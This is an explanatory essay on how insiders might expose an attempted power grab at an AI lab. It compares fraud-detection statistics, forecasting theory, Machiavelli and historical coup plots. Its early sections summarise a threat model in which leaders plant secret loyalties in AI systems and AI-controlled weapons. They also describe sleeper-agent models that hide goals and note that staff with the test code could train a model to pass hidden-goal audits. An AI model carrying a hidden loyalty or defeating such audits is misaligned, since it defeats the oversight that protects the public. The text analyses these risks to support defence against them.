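# Betrayed coups, leaked state secrets and refused orders as precedents for exposing a power grab at an AI lab

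## An AI lab power grab and the search for precedents

An AI lab power grab is an attempt by the leaders of a frontier AI company or project to gain illegitimate control over a state, using AI systems they control. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems of their day. No attempt of this kind is known, so anyone estimating how one would end has to reason from other events.

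Much of the estimate depends on insiders, meaning people who learn of the scheme through a position inside the organisation, whether or not they take part in it. An insider might warn the government, hand documents to a newspaper or refuse to do the work. Forecasts of how likely that is often rely on data about corporate fraud, because researchers have counted how often employees expose it. Other precedents include coup plots betrayed by participants, orders refused by military officers who considered them illegitimate, and leaks of state secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, and Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, disclosed American surveillance programmes in 2013. Whether any of these precedents is a better guide than fraud depends on what an AI lab power grab would involve.

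### How a lab might take over a state

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The AI systems they consider would surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In their view, the likely culprits include leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

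Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove that dependence, and the report names three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a lab builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management rejects them, saying they would hurt productivity. Nobody needs to be plotting a power grab when this decision is made, but the finished system will carry out unethical requests as long as they are legal, and these may include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model.

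The second risk factor is a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users or institution while advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive could direct the lab's internal AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until compromised models were running military equipment. Researchers have already produced "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025, Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expected that to change once AI systems did most of the research and development, since fewer humans would be watching the process.

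The third factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If everyone had the same AI, different groups could keep each other in check. But training costs may reduce the number of frontier labs, and labs are unlikely to release their most dangerous capabilities. Inside a lab, a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the best models, citing productivity or legal liability. Exclusive access also makes the other two factors worse. An executive with sole control of the strongest research models can use them to plant loyalties that outside auditors, working with weaker tools, fail to find.

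A lab has no army, so it would need another way to gain military force. Forethought describes three ways a company could do this: building secret loyalties into AI systems that the armed forces buy, hacking autonomous weapons already in service, and rapidly building its own weapons in automated factories while concealing the build-up. Only the build-up would work against a military that had not yet deployed such systems. All three require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when the report called AI too limited to give significant help with a coup. AI systems have advanced a long way since then, so that judgement applies only to the AI of that date.

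In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson called the company-led version a more speculative idea because history offers so little like it. The cases he could cite involved rich American companies operating in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup to suit its own interests. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its products on its own government. He explains that weapons have so far needed soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law, and that several competing suppliers would have had to collude. He expects AI to weaken both obstacles, but others would remain. A real military would run hundreds of different specialised systems, and a lab would have to keep hidden control over all the relevant ones while contractors reviewed the designs and security officers looked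 for foreign spies.

A president who wants military robots to obey him can say so in public and claim the authority of a commander-in-chief. A company chief has no such claim and must hide an AI's loyalty to him. Davidson told AXRP that the concealment could fail in several ways: outside customers might run tests the company did not foresee, employees might have deeper tools for analysing the model, records of the training data might survive, and somebody might run a new test on a stored copy five years later. So a lab has more to fear from exposure than a head of state does, and some of the evidence would be stored on disks as well as in insiders' memories.

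### Preparation, recruitment, open action

An attempt can be divided into three stages. During hidden preparation, the leaders acquire the means to seize power while the organisation appears to operate normally. During the recruitment of helpers, they bring in the people whose work, authority or silence they need. Open action begins when they use those means against the state and outsiders can see it happening. The stages may overlap, and a lab's leaders might recruit twice, first among its engineers and later among officials.

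Ordinary military coups go through all three. On AXRP, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that the plotters' central task is to make every soldier expect every other soldier to go along. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, and most want to end up on the winning side. One common tactic is to call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for objections. Some commanders do support it, while others who gave vague answers when the plotters sounded them out now see nobody object. The plotters then take the radio stations and a few important buildings and declare that the old government has fallen. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way even if the majority would have preferred the old government, because those in the majority don't know how many others agree with them.

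Before the meeting, a single commander could have ruined the plan by telephoning the government. After the broadcast, the government already knew about it, so a warning was no longer useful, though a commander could still refuse to move his troops.

The longest scenario in Forethought's report consists almost entirely of hidden preparation, and the plotter recruits hardly anyone. In 2030 the United States gathers frontier AI development into one government project under a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then orders those systems to build loyalty to him into everything they design. Security tests don't detect this. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to him, and when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

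With less capable AI he would have needed colleagues. Davidson suggested on AXRP that the people best placed to help are the staff in charge of post-training, the late phase in which a lab shapes a model's personality and goals. The ideal conspiracy would also include the team that tests models for hidden aims. The post-training staff could manage without the testers if they had the tests' code, because they could then teach the model to pass.

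### Betrayal, leak and refusal

Insiders can hinder a scheme by betrayal, leak or refusal. In a betrayal, someone who has joined the plot or been invited to join reveals it to the people it threatens. In a leak, an insider gives secret information to the press, legislators or the public without permission. In a refusal, someone ordered to carry out part of the scheme openly declines or stalls.

| | Who acts | At which stage | Whom they address | What they risk |
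|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | A participant, or someone invited to join | Hidden preparation and recruitment | Those the scheme threatens | Revenge by the plotters; punishment for their own part |
| Leak | An insider, who need not have taken part | Any stage, with most effect during hidden preparation | The press, legislators or the public | Dismissal, prosecution, exile |
| Refusal | A person with orders to carry out part of the scheme | Whenever the order arrives, most often in open action | The superior who gave the order, or nobody if they merely delay | Dismissal or arrest, and worse if the scheme succeeds |

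One person can do more than one of these. An engineer who declines to plant a secret loyalty and then calls a senator has both refused and leaked. The distinction still matters for counting precedents, because betrayals come from the history of coups, leaks from the history of state secrets, and refusals largely from military history.

Exposure occurs when someone outside the scheme who could oppose it receives information good enough to act on. Betrayals and leaks may or may not achieve this. A vague warning that the recipient ignores for lack of detail does not count as exposure. A refusal can stop a scheme without exposure if the leaders lose their nerve and nobody outside hears of it. Exposure can also come from an auditor who finds a hidden loyalty in a model, or from an employee who reports through an authorised channel. Forethought recommends secure channels for such reports, with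 protection from retaliation, in case other forms of transparency fail.

### Which past cases to count

To estimate odds, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. *Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), explains why such a class is useful. People rely on singular information about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, even when that information is scanty and unreliable. They neglect distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels.

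The neglect leads planners to underestimate the risk of delay. A building will be finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time feels safe, but the chance that at least one will happen may be substantial. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking how long such projects usually take, without trying to foresee how this one will fail.

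Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view, and traced the idea to his time on a team that expected to finish a textbook in about two years. In his account in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked a colleague named Seymour how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated from memory that 40 percent had failed and that the others had needed seven to ten years. His informal estimate was much closer than the team's. According to Collins in *The outside view*, the book took eight years and nobody ever used it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which Kahneman wrote with Dan Lovallo in 1993, links the inside view to forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios.

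The story of Dr Reeves is a scenario of that sort. It helps show which steps a power grab needs, but it is a poor basis for estimating odds. Imagining a lab's staff one by one is also a poor way to estimate the chance of exposure, because each engineer, considered alone, will probably seem unlikely to talk, just as each strike or storm seems unlikely to delay the building.

One difficulty with the outside view is that every case belongs to many classes, which can give very different odds. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status* gives a 60-year-old white American man a 14.5 percent chance of dying within ten years if his smoking history is ignored. The figure is 9.7 percent if he has never smoked, 13.2 percent if he used to smoke and 27.3 percent if he smokes now. Not every division matters, though. His chance of dying in an accident is 0.6 or 0.7 percent whatever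 his smoking history.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever an event fits several classes and its probability depends on which class we choose. Many regard it as a defect of frequentism, which defines a probability as the frequency of an outcome within some class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the rival doctrines also face versions of it, including subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. An expert who puts the chance of exposure at 60 percent has still classified the case in one of several possible ways, so replacing frequencies with expert judgement doesn't avoid the problem.

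An AI lab power grab is, among other things, a crime by company executives, a conspiracy against a government, a secret inside a large technical organisation and a series of illegitimate orders. Each description points to different past cases, which give different odds. Researchers studying mortality could compare 954,029 people and see that smoking matters for some causes of death and not for others. There is no comparable set of past lab power grabs, so researchers cannot check whether the political aim or the size of the company matters. A more recent philosophical paper, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, finds that statistical tools reduce the problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but do not solve it for an individual case, which is what a forecaster has here.

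Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class of precedents gives the best statistics but may mix cases too different to compare, while a narrower class fits better but may have too few cases to show the full range of outcomes. For example, Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are very rare in robust democracies, and the frontier labs are mostly in the United States. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested changing the quantity one predicts. Two engineering projects with very different costs can still be compared by the percentage by which they overran their budgets.

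### Quantities that carry over

Frauds, coups and state secrets vary widely in size and duration, but a few quantities make them easier to compare.

The exposure share is the fraction of all schemes of a kind, known and unknown, that somebody exposes before they succeed. The unknown schemes make it hard to estimate. Suppose that of ten plots, four were exposed in time, two succeeded, and the plotters quietly dropped the other four. The exposure share is 40 percent, but a historian who can find only the first six will calculate 67 percent.

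The informed group is the people who know enough to recognise the scheme and describe it. It is usually far smaller than the workforce. If six engineers at a lab know that a model has a secret loyalty, the informed group is those six and the leaders who gave the order. A colleague who noticed an odd file in the training data and thought no more of it is not part of the group. Some of Forethought's proposals would enlarge the group, for instance by telling a significant number of employees what the lab's models can do and who is using them for what.

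The leak rate per person is the chance that one informed person exposes the scheme in one year. A secret shared by twenty people for five years and one shared by a hundred people for one year both amount to a hundred person-years. The two secrets should come out about equally often, but this depends heavily on the assumption that individuals are about equally likely to talk in both cases.

A power grab is complete once exposure can no longer undo it, which may be before or after its leaders take power. Davidson mentioned on AXRP a military coup in Ghana whose leaders later gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. That coup was not yet complete when the soldiers took over. With secret loyalties, a power grab could be complete before anyone moves against the government, because exposure may come too late once the compromised AI systems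 control enough of a country's weapons. An insider's deadline for exposing the scheme is therefore its completion, regardless of what the public can see by then.

### Why look beyond fraud

Fraud has a practical advantage as a precedent because researchers have counted cases of it. The argument for looking beyond fraud rests on three supposed differences between a fraud and a power grab.

The first is political power. Executives who falsify accounts want money or want to keep their jobs, and they remain subject to the same courts and police even if they succeed. Leaders who take over a state control the courts and police, which changes what they can promise people who help and what they can do to people who talk.

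The second difference is that people who seize power nearly always claim to serve a cause, which is hard to do when recruiting someone for accounting fraud. Davidson told AXRP that would-be autocrats need a cause to rally supporters who would not join a power grab without one. A lab's leaders might say that they are preventing a catastrophe or keeping a dangerous technology from a foreign rival. Helpers who believe this have a reason to keep quiet that an accountant hiding losses does not.

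The third is powerful adversaries. The victims of a fraud are mostly investors and customers who do not know they are being cheated. A power grab threatens a government with police and intelligence services, and probably rival labs and foreign states too. These adversaries can search for a plot and protect or reward anyone who reports it, so the plotters have reason to tell as few people as possible.

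## How often insiders expose corporate fraud

Economists have used lawsuits, news reports and corrected accounts to work out who exposes fraud at large companies. The collapse of one large auditor also let them estimate how many frauds are never exposed.

### Who exposes a fraud first

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), began with 2,171 investor lawsuits against companies between 1996 and 2004. Specialist law firms sue almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company is unlikely to escape a lawsuit. The greater risk is counting companies that did nothing wrong. The researchers therefore kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits. They then dropped suits that judges dismissed, settlements below $3 million, cases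 where the wrongdoer was an outside party such as an underwriter, and 14 companies that could not have known their optimistic statements would prove wrong. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because the companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find whoever had started the exposure. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because they did not count people who added details to a scandal already coming out. A law student and at least one of the researchers coded each case independently, and the researchers coded every case again a year later. As another check, they looked at share prices, which fell on average by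 about 20 percent in the two days around each supposed exposure.

In roughly 30 percent of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152 cases, more than any other group, which is about 12 percent of all 216. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent of the 152, and industry regulators and the media 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10.5 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, 7 percent.

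Employees may have helped expose more than 17 percent of these frauds, because a reporter's scoop can begin with a secret tip, and the researchers could credit an employee only if some trace of the tip survived. But the sample includes only frauds that came to light, so the 17 percent figure does not measure how likely insiders are to expose a fraud. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, and often helping. If so, most of these companies had employees who knew about the fraud but were not the first to expose it.

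### What happens to employees who talk

The researchers examined 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud. In 37 percent of them the employee hid their identity, leaving 17 named people. Of those, 14 (82 percent) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many also reported moving to another industry, and often another town, to escape harassment. Several told reporters some version of "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

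About a third of the named employees seem to have exposed the fraud to avoid legal liability for their involvement in it. Another 29 percent had sued over being fired, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired them for complaining internally or they had exposed the fraud in revenge.

Employees also exposed a larger share of frauds where they were more likely to be rewarded. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Two employees in the sample received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and for how many layers of management an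 industry's companies had. They found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the reform that followed Enron, had any effect.

### Estimating the frauds nobody found

A sample of exposed frauds cannot show what fraction of all frauds comes out. In a later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate that fraction.

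Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, suspicion fell on every Andersen client. They all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists and short sellers were looking for the next Enron. Companies with other auditors faced much less scrutiny. The researchers counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. The people committing those frauds could not have known that Andersen was about to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

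The method rests on two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and everyone else's. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every existing fraud at the former Andersen clients. If both hold, the share of frauds that normally comes out is a simple ratio:

share exposed in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

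In a hypothetical example, 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies each have 100 frauds. The new auditors and journalists find all 100 at the former Andersen clients, but only 33 come out at the other companies, so the detection rate there is 33 percent. A researcher can calculate this rate from the exposed frauds alone, because the 100 found at the former Andersen clients show how many the other group must have had.

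Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, using four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share that normally comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Securities frauds exposed through auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Investor lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement actions | 59 | 52% |

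They trust the first two rows most, since new auditors are good at finding false accounts but less likely to uncover something like the price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's, which led to an investor lawsuit without any accounting violation. Pooling those two rows gave a best estimate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent, so about two in three frauds stay hidden. Applied to the rate of known securities fraud, this implies that about 10 percent of large listed companies are committing such fraud in an average year.

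If the second assumption fails, the true share is lower than the calculated one. Suppose the extra scrutiny found only 80 of the 100 frauds at former Andersen clients. The calculation would then be 33 divided by 80, or 41 percent, although the true share is still 33 percent. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the share of frauds exposed, as long as the first assumption holds.

The evidence for that first assumption is fairly good. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. A second comparison, covering 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But the ratio for investor lawsuits was still 0.63, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

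The 33 percent figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The estimate from frauds exposed through auditors rests on only 21 cases, and it doubles to 59 percent when the researchers leave out communications and transport companies. The estimate from corrected accounts is much steadier, staying between 30 and 40 percent whichever industry or region they remove, but a company can correct its accounts without having committed fraud. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the share at one quarter. The 2023 paper also cites a statistical model of how chief executives manipulate accounts, in which the chance of detection is only 6 percent. One in three is a reasonable working figure, and the true share is more likely to be below it than far above it.

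### Why this is hard to repeat for coups and secrets

The Andersen method required thousands of similar companies, some of which suddenly came under closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. It also required written accounts that a new auditor could re-examine years later.

Researchers have an estimate, though a debatable one, of how much corporate fraud stays hidden, but for most political precedents they have to guess. To make a similar estimate for coups, investigators would have to inspect the armed forces of one in five countries without warning, find every plot under way, and leave the other countries alone for comparison. Even then, they might miss plots that were discussed and then dropped. State secrets leave more records, but researchers would need access to those secrets to count the ones that never leaked.

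### How long frauds last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have handled. The latest survey report, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Most were small compared with Enron, and the median loss was $104,000. In 90 percent of cases, an employee stole or misused the employer's property. Only 6 percent involved false financial statements, the type of fraud closest to the large ones described above.

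The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, while 5 percent lasted more than five years. The median duration was 23 months for frauds by owners and executives, 8 months for those by ordinary employees, and 24 months for false financial statements.

The median fraud took 12 months to come out whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more, even though each extra participant was another person who could talk. This doesn't prove that extra participants add no risk of exposure, because larger groups stole far more and may have been better at hiding it.

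These durations come only from detected frauds. They exclude schemes that are still running undetected or that ended unnoticed, so the average fraud probably lasts longer than the survey suggests.

Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, which suggests that their tips uncovered about a quarter of all the cases. Some of the 14 percent of tips that were anonymous probably came from employees too.

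That is higher than the employees' share of large corporate frauds, but ACFE includes tips that stay inside the organisation. Of the whistleblowers who went to a person instead of using a formal channel, 32 percent first told their direct supervisor. Organisations alerted the media in only 1 percent of cases. Telling a supervisor can stop a clerk who is forging invoices, but if the company's leaders are running the scheme, the report may go straight to them.

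### A naive forecast for an AI lab

A naive forecaster would treat an AI lab power grab as one more fraud by the executives of a large American company, and would start with a one in three chance that anybody exposes it. This is still more careful than guessing from memory, because people who do that will probably think of Theranos, Volkswagen or Boeing. Those scandals all became public, so they make exposure seem more likely than it is.

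The chance that an employee is the first to expose it is much smaller. Taking 17 percent of one third gives about 6 percent, and using the employees' 12 percent share of all 216 cases gives 4 percent. If the government offered large rewards, the forecaster might use the health-care figure of 41 percent, which gives about 14 percent. These estimates combine results from different samples and leave out employees who secretly tipped off a reporter or regulator. But even if an employee were behind every exposure, the chance could not exceed one in three.

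Exposure might also come too late. If half of exposed frauds come to light within two years, as the median for false financial statements suggests, the chance that anyone exposes the lab's scheme in its first two years is only about one in six.

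## Why participants betray coup plots, and when they do not

Executives can often falsify accounts with the staff they already have, but coup plotters usually have to recruit soldiers and officials from outside their own circle. Anyone they approach can warn the government instead of joining. How often people do so depends a good deal on what they expect everyone else to do.

### The plotter's dilemma

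Each recruit makes a plot stronger but is also a possible informer. Suppose each member has a 3 percent chance of giving the plot away before the planned date, independently of the others. A plot with 10 members then has a 74 percent chance of staying secret. But ten people may be too few to seize a capital. If they have only a 20 percent chance of succeeding even with complete surprise, their overall chance of success is about 15 percent. With 30 members, the chance of success given surprise might rise to 60 percent, while the chance of staying secret falls to 40 percent, which makes the overall chance 24 percent. A plot with 100 members might be almost certain to succeed if it stayed secret, but the chance of that is only 5 percent. Of these three sizes, 30 gives the best chance of success, but the plot would still probably fail.

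These figures are invented, and their weakest assumption is that each person decides independently whether to talk. A recruit's decision depends partly on whether he thinks someone else will talk first.

An officer whom a plotter has just approached can join, stay silent or report the plot. Each outcome below has a score relative to his life before the approach, which counts as zero. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the coup always succeeds if nobody exposes it.

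| His choice | Nobody else exposes the plot | Somebody else exposes it first |
|---|---|---|
| Join | +50 (promotion under the new rulers) | −100 (execution) |
| Stay silent | 0 | −40 (prison for hiding what he knew) |
| Report | +20 (reward from the government) | 0 (pardon, but no reward) |

If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody else will talk first, joining is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 points. The same calculation for the other choices, and for higher levels of fear, gives these values:

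| Chance that somebody else talks first | Join | Stay silent | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +35 | −4 | +18 |
| 30% | +5 | −12 | +14 |
| 50% | −25 | −20 | +10 |

Reporting becomes better than joining once the chance passes 23 percent. The officer may like the plotters' cause just as much at 30 percent as he did at 10, but he is more afraid of reporting too late. The other recruits face the same choice, and each has more reason to report if he suspects that the others are getting nervous. A plot can therefore last for months while everyone expects the others to stay loyal, then collapse after a single arrest or rumour.

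Plotters also need their recruits to act together. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fits a model of coups to data from many countries. The model separates the benefits of joining a successful coup from the strength of the regime and the quality of potential participants' information. Better information helps participants coordinate, but a plotter who reassures recruits by telling them who else has joined also gives each of them more names to hand to the police.

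Two changes to the example make the officer less likely to report. In the first, he sees a one in five chance that the official he tells belongs to the plot and will have him killed, an outcome worth −100 points. At the 30 percent level of fear, the value of reporting then falls from 14 points to about −9, and joining is his best choice again. In the second, he trusts the official but would feel deep shame at betraying his friends, worth −40 points. At the 50 percent level, reporting is then worth −30 and joining −25, so his best choice is to stay silent, which is worth −20.

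### Machiavelli on conspiracies

Niccolò Machiavelli analysed the same problem in the 1510s, in the longest chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, titled *Of Conspiracies* in the Standard Ebooks edition. The chapter deals mostly with plots to kill a ruler. He thought that many people plot but few succeed, because plotters face danger while planning, while acting and afterwards. He considered planning the most dangerous stage.

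In his account, rulers discover plots by report or by inference. Reports come from treachery or carelessness. Treachery is likely because a plotter can approach only friends who would die for him, of whom he may have one or two, and people with a grudge against the ruler. Telling a man with a grudge about the plot is risky because he can win the ruler's favour by revealing it, and that prospect may end his grudge. Careless plotters confide in a lover or talk where a servant can hear them. Dymnus, who plotted against Alexander the Great, told a youth he loved, who told another man, who told the king.

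Someone outside a plot can infer it from the plotters' behavior and expose it, even if no plotter informs. On the day before a group led by the Roman nobleman Piso was to kill the emperor Nero, a member named Scaevinus made his will, freed his slaves and told a former slave, Milichus, to sharpen an old dagger and prepare bandages. Milichus worked out what this meant and told Nero. Nero's men arrested Scaevinus and another plotter, Natalis, who gave different accounts of a recent long private talk between them, and both confessed under torture. Machiavelli thought that arresting any two plotters would expose a plot, because no two people can agree on every detail of a false story.

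Machiavelli concluded that a secret known to more than three or four people will come out. He acknowledged exceptions, such as the Pazzi family's 1478 plot against the Medici, the rulers of Florence. More than fifty people knew of it, and nobody gave it away before the attack. But he wrote that people regard such cases as miracles.

Machiavelli's main remedy was to give accomplices no time to inform. Nelematus gathered his friends in his house, urged them to overthrow the local tyrant, and had his slaves shut the doors when some of them asked for time to think. He then threatened to hand them all to the tyrant unless they acted at once. Darius of Persia, hearing similar hesitation among seven nobles, said he would go and accuse the others himself if they didn't act immediately. The others then knew that he would almost certainly inform if they delayed, and they had no time to reach the palace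 before him. Machiavelli advised a plotter who had to tell someone earlier to tell only one person and put nothing in writing, so that he could deny everything if that person talked.

Machiavelli claimed that practically everyone who used the last-minute method had succeeded. But he took his examples from stories that ancient historians had thought worth recording, and they may have left out attempts that failed because a frightened guest fled.

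Machiavelli thought informers mattered less when the target was a republic. An ambitious citizen can gather power there by ordinary means without telling anyone what he wants it for, and republics are slow to become alarmed. When the senate of Carthage discovered that a leading citizen, Hanno, planned to poison all its members at his daughter's wedding, it only passed a law limiting spending on banquets and weddings. Machiavelli found few or no plots against a republic that had been stopped at the planning stage. AI lab leaders who gained power through a series of ordinary business decisions would resemble these citizens more than the men who tried to stab Nero.

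### Three plots that came out late

The Gunpowder Plot had thirteen members, far more than Machiavelli's limit of three or four. They were English Catholics, led by Robert Catesby, who planned to blow up the House of Lords with King James I inside. They began in May 1604, but plague twice delayed the opening of Parliament, eventually to 5 November 1605. Francis Tresham joined last, in October 1605.

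According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, an unknown person stopped a footman of Lord Monteagle, Tresham's brother-in-law, in the street on 26 October and gave him a letter. The writer told Monteagle to stay away from Parliament, which would receive "a terrible blow", but named no plotter and did not mention gunpowder. Monteagle took the letter straight to the Earl of Salisbury, the king's chief minister, and the king heard about it on 1 November. According to UK Parliament's chronology, Catesby and another plotter accused Tresham on 1 and 2 November of informing, and the group decided on 3 November to carry on anyway. On the night of 4 November, searchers found Guy Fawkes under the House of Lords with 36 barrels of gunpowder.

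Nobody knows who wrote the letter. UK Parliament's *Discovery and flight* calls Tresham the most likely author but mentions a theory that someone linked to the government wrote it, perhaps Salisbury himself. An older study on Project Gutenberg, *The Identification of the Writer of the Anonymous Letter to Lord Monteagle*, attributes the handwriting to William Vavasour, a dependant of the Tresham family. Much of the evidence about the discovery comes from Salisbury's side. For example, The National Archives' *How the Gunpowder Treason was discovered* relies on a letter that his secretary wrote on 7 November. If Tresham was responsible, he found a way to save a relative without confessing or naming his friends, an option that the simple example leaves out. He still died a prisoner in the Tower of London that December.

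Iran's Nojeh plot of July 1980 was much larger. *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics* (Gasiorowski, 2002) reconstructs it from long interviews with five of its leaders. A retired colonel, Muhammad Baqir Bani-Amiri, and the exiled former prime minister Shahpour Bakhtiar agreed in September 1979 to overthrow the new Islamic government. By July 1980 they had 700 to 750 soldiers and police and 300 to 400 civilians. Paratroopers were to seize the Nojeh air base on the night of 9 July, and pilots would then bomb the home of Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, and other targets in Tehran.

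The leaders expected leaks and tried to make them harmless. They divided the members into cells, so most people knew only a few others. Two recruits in military intelligence checked the personnel files of anyone the group wanted to approach, and two paid contacts in the Revolutionary Guard's intelligence branch reported on the government's own investigations. When the government arrested three early members for other reasons, none of them revealed the plan. The leaders told the paratroopers and pilots where and when to meet only a day or two beforehand.

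The plot nevertheless collapsed on the night it was due to start. From about 10 p.m., Revolutionary Guards arrested 50 to 60 paratroopers as they arrived near the base. The pilots found nobody to meet them and went home, and the units in Tehran never received their signal. The government eventually arrested 284 participants and executed 144.

How the government found out about the plot is still uncertain. In the official version, a pilot went to a senior cleric early on 9 July and told him the main details. The plot's surviving leaders dispute this because the security forces would then have had at least twelve hours to prepare, yet they left a commando team in Tehran undisturbed all night. The leaders blame two colleagues who phoned Paris that evening and revealed the time and place, which they say someone there passed on. But the first arrests came only about three hours after those calls,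 which seems too soon for the news to have reached Tehran and for guards to have got to the base. Gasiorowski finds neither version persuasive.

In yet another account, President Bani-Sadr claimed at the time that the government had known the details for a month, according to The Press' *Bani-Sadr* (1980). Gasiorowski rejects this because the plot's leaders were at their headquarters almost continuously in the days before 9 July and nobody arrested them. He thinks many people had heard that something was coming, but that the essential details stayed secret until the last day. By his figures, about 300 members had been in the military branch for four months or more by then, or roughly 100 person-years without a fatal leak. But most of them knew only a small part of the plan, so the informed group was much smaller.

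The informer in the attempted Turkish coup of 15 July 2016 is known, although officials identify him only as Major O.K. He was an army pilot who had been in contact until 2014 with the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which the Turkish government blames for the coup. Cumhuriyet's *15 July's enigmatic figure escapes prosecution* quotes his interview with prosecutors. A fellow pilot, Deniz Aldemir, phoned him on 13 July while he was on holiday and asked him to be at the base on the 15th. When O.K. arrived, Aldemir told him there would be action that night, he would seize Hakan Fidan, the head of the national intelligence agency MİT, and a lot of blood would flow. O.K. made an excuse, left the base and reached MİT by taxi at about 2.20 p.m., less than 13 hours before the plotters intended to start at 3 a.m.

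O.K. says he told MİT that there might be a coup. Uludağ notes in *The enigma of the coup tip-off officer* that the commander of the land forces described a narrower warning, about unauthorised helicopter flights and the seizure of Fidan. Fidan telephoned the deputy chief of the general staff at 4.16 p.m., and at 6.30 the chief of staff grounded all aircraft. The order took another 35 minutes to reach the air force's operations centre. Neither Fidan nor the chief of staff directly informed the president.

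Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government newspaper, reports from an indictment that a general in the plot saw Fidan arrive at army headquarters and warned a colleague that arrests were coming. The plotters brought the start forward to 8.30 p.m. instead of giving up. The attempt killed 248 people and had failed by morning. Prosecutors believe that the rush disrupted the plan and helped to defeat it. This is plausible, but crowds and loyal units also resisted, so we cannot know whether the coup would have failed without the warning.

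Machiavelli's *Discourses* cover the mistakes both sides made. Aldemir told his recruit on the day of the coup, as the book recommends, but then let him walk out of the base. Fidan and the generals let the plotters see that they were worried before they could stop them. Machiavelli advised a ruler to hide his knowledge of a plot until he has enough force to crush it, because plotters who realise he knows will attack at once. When Rome heard that two legions planned to seize Capua, a consul announced that the legions would stay there as usual, so the plotters would think they had plenty of time.

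### The German plotters against Hitler

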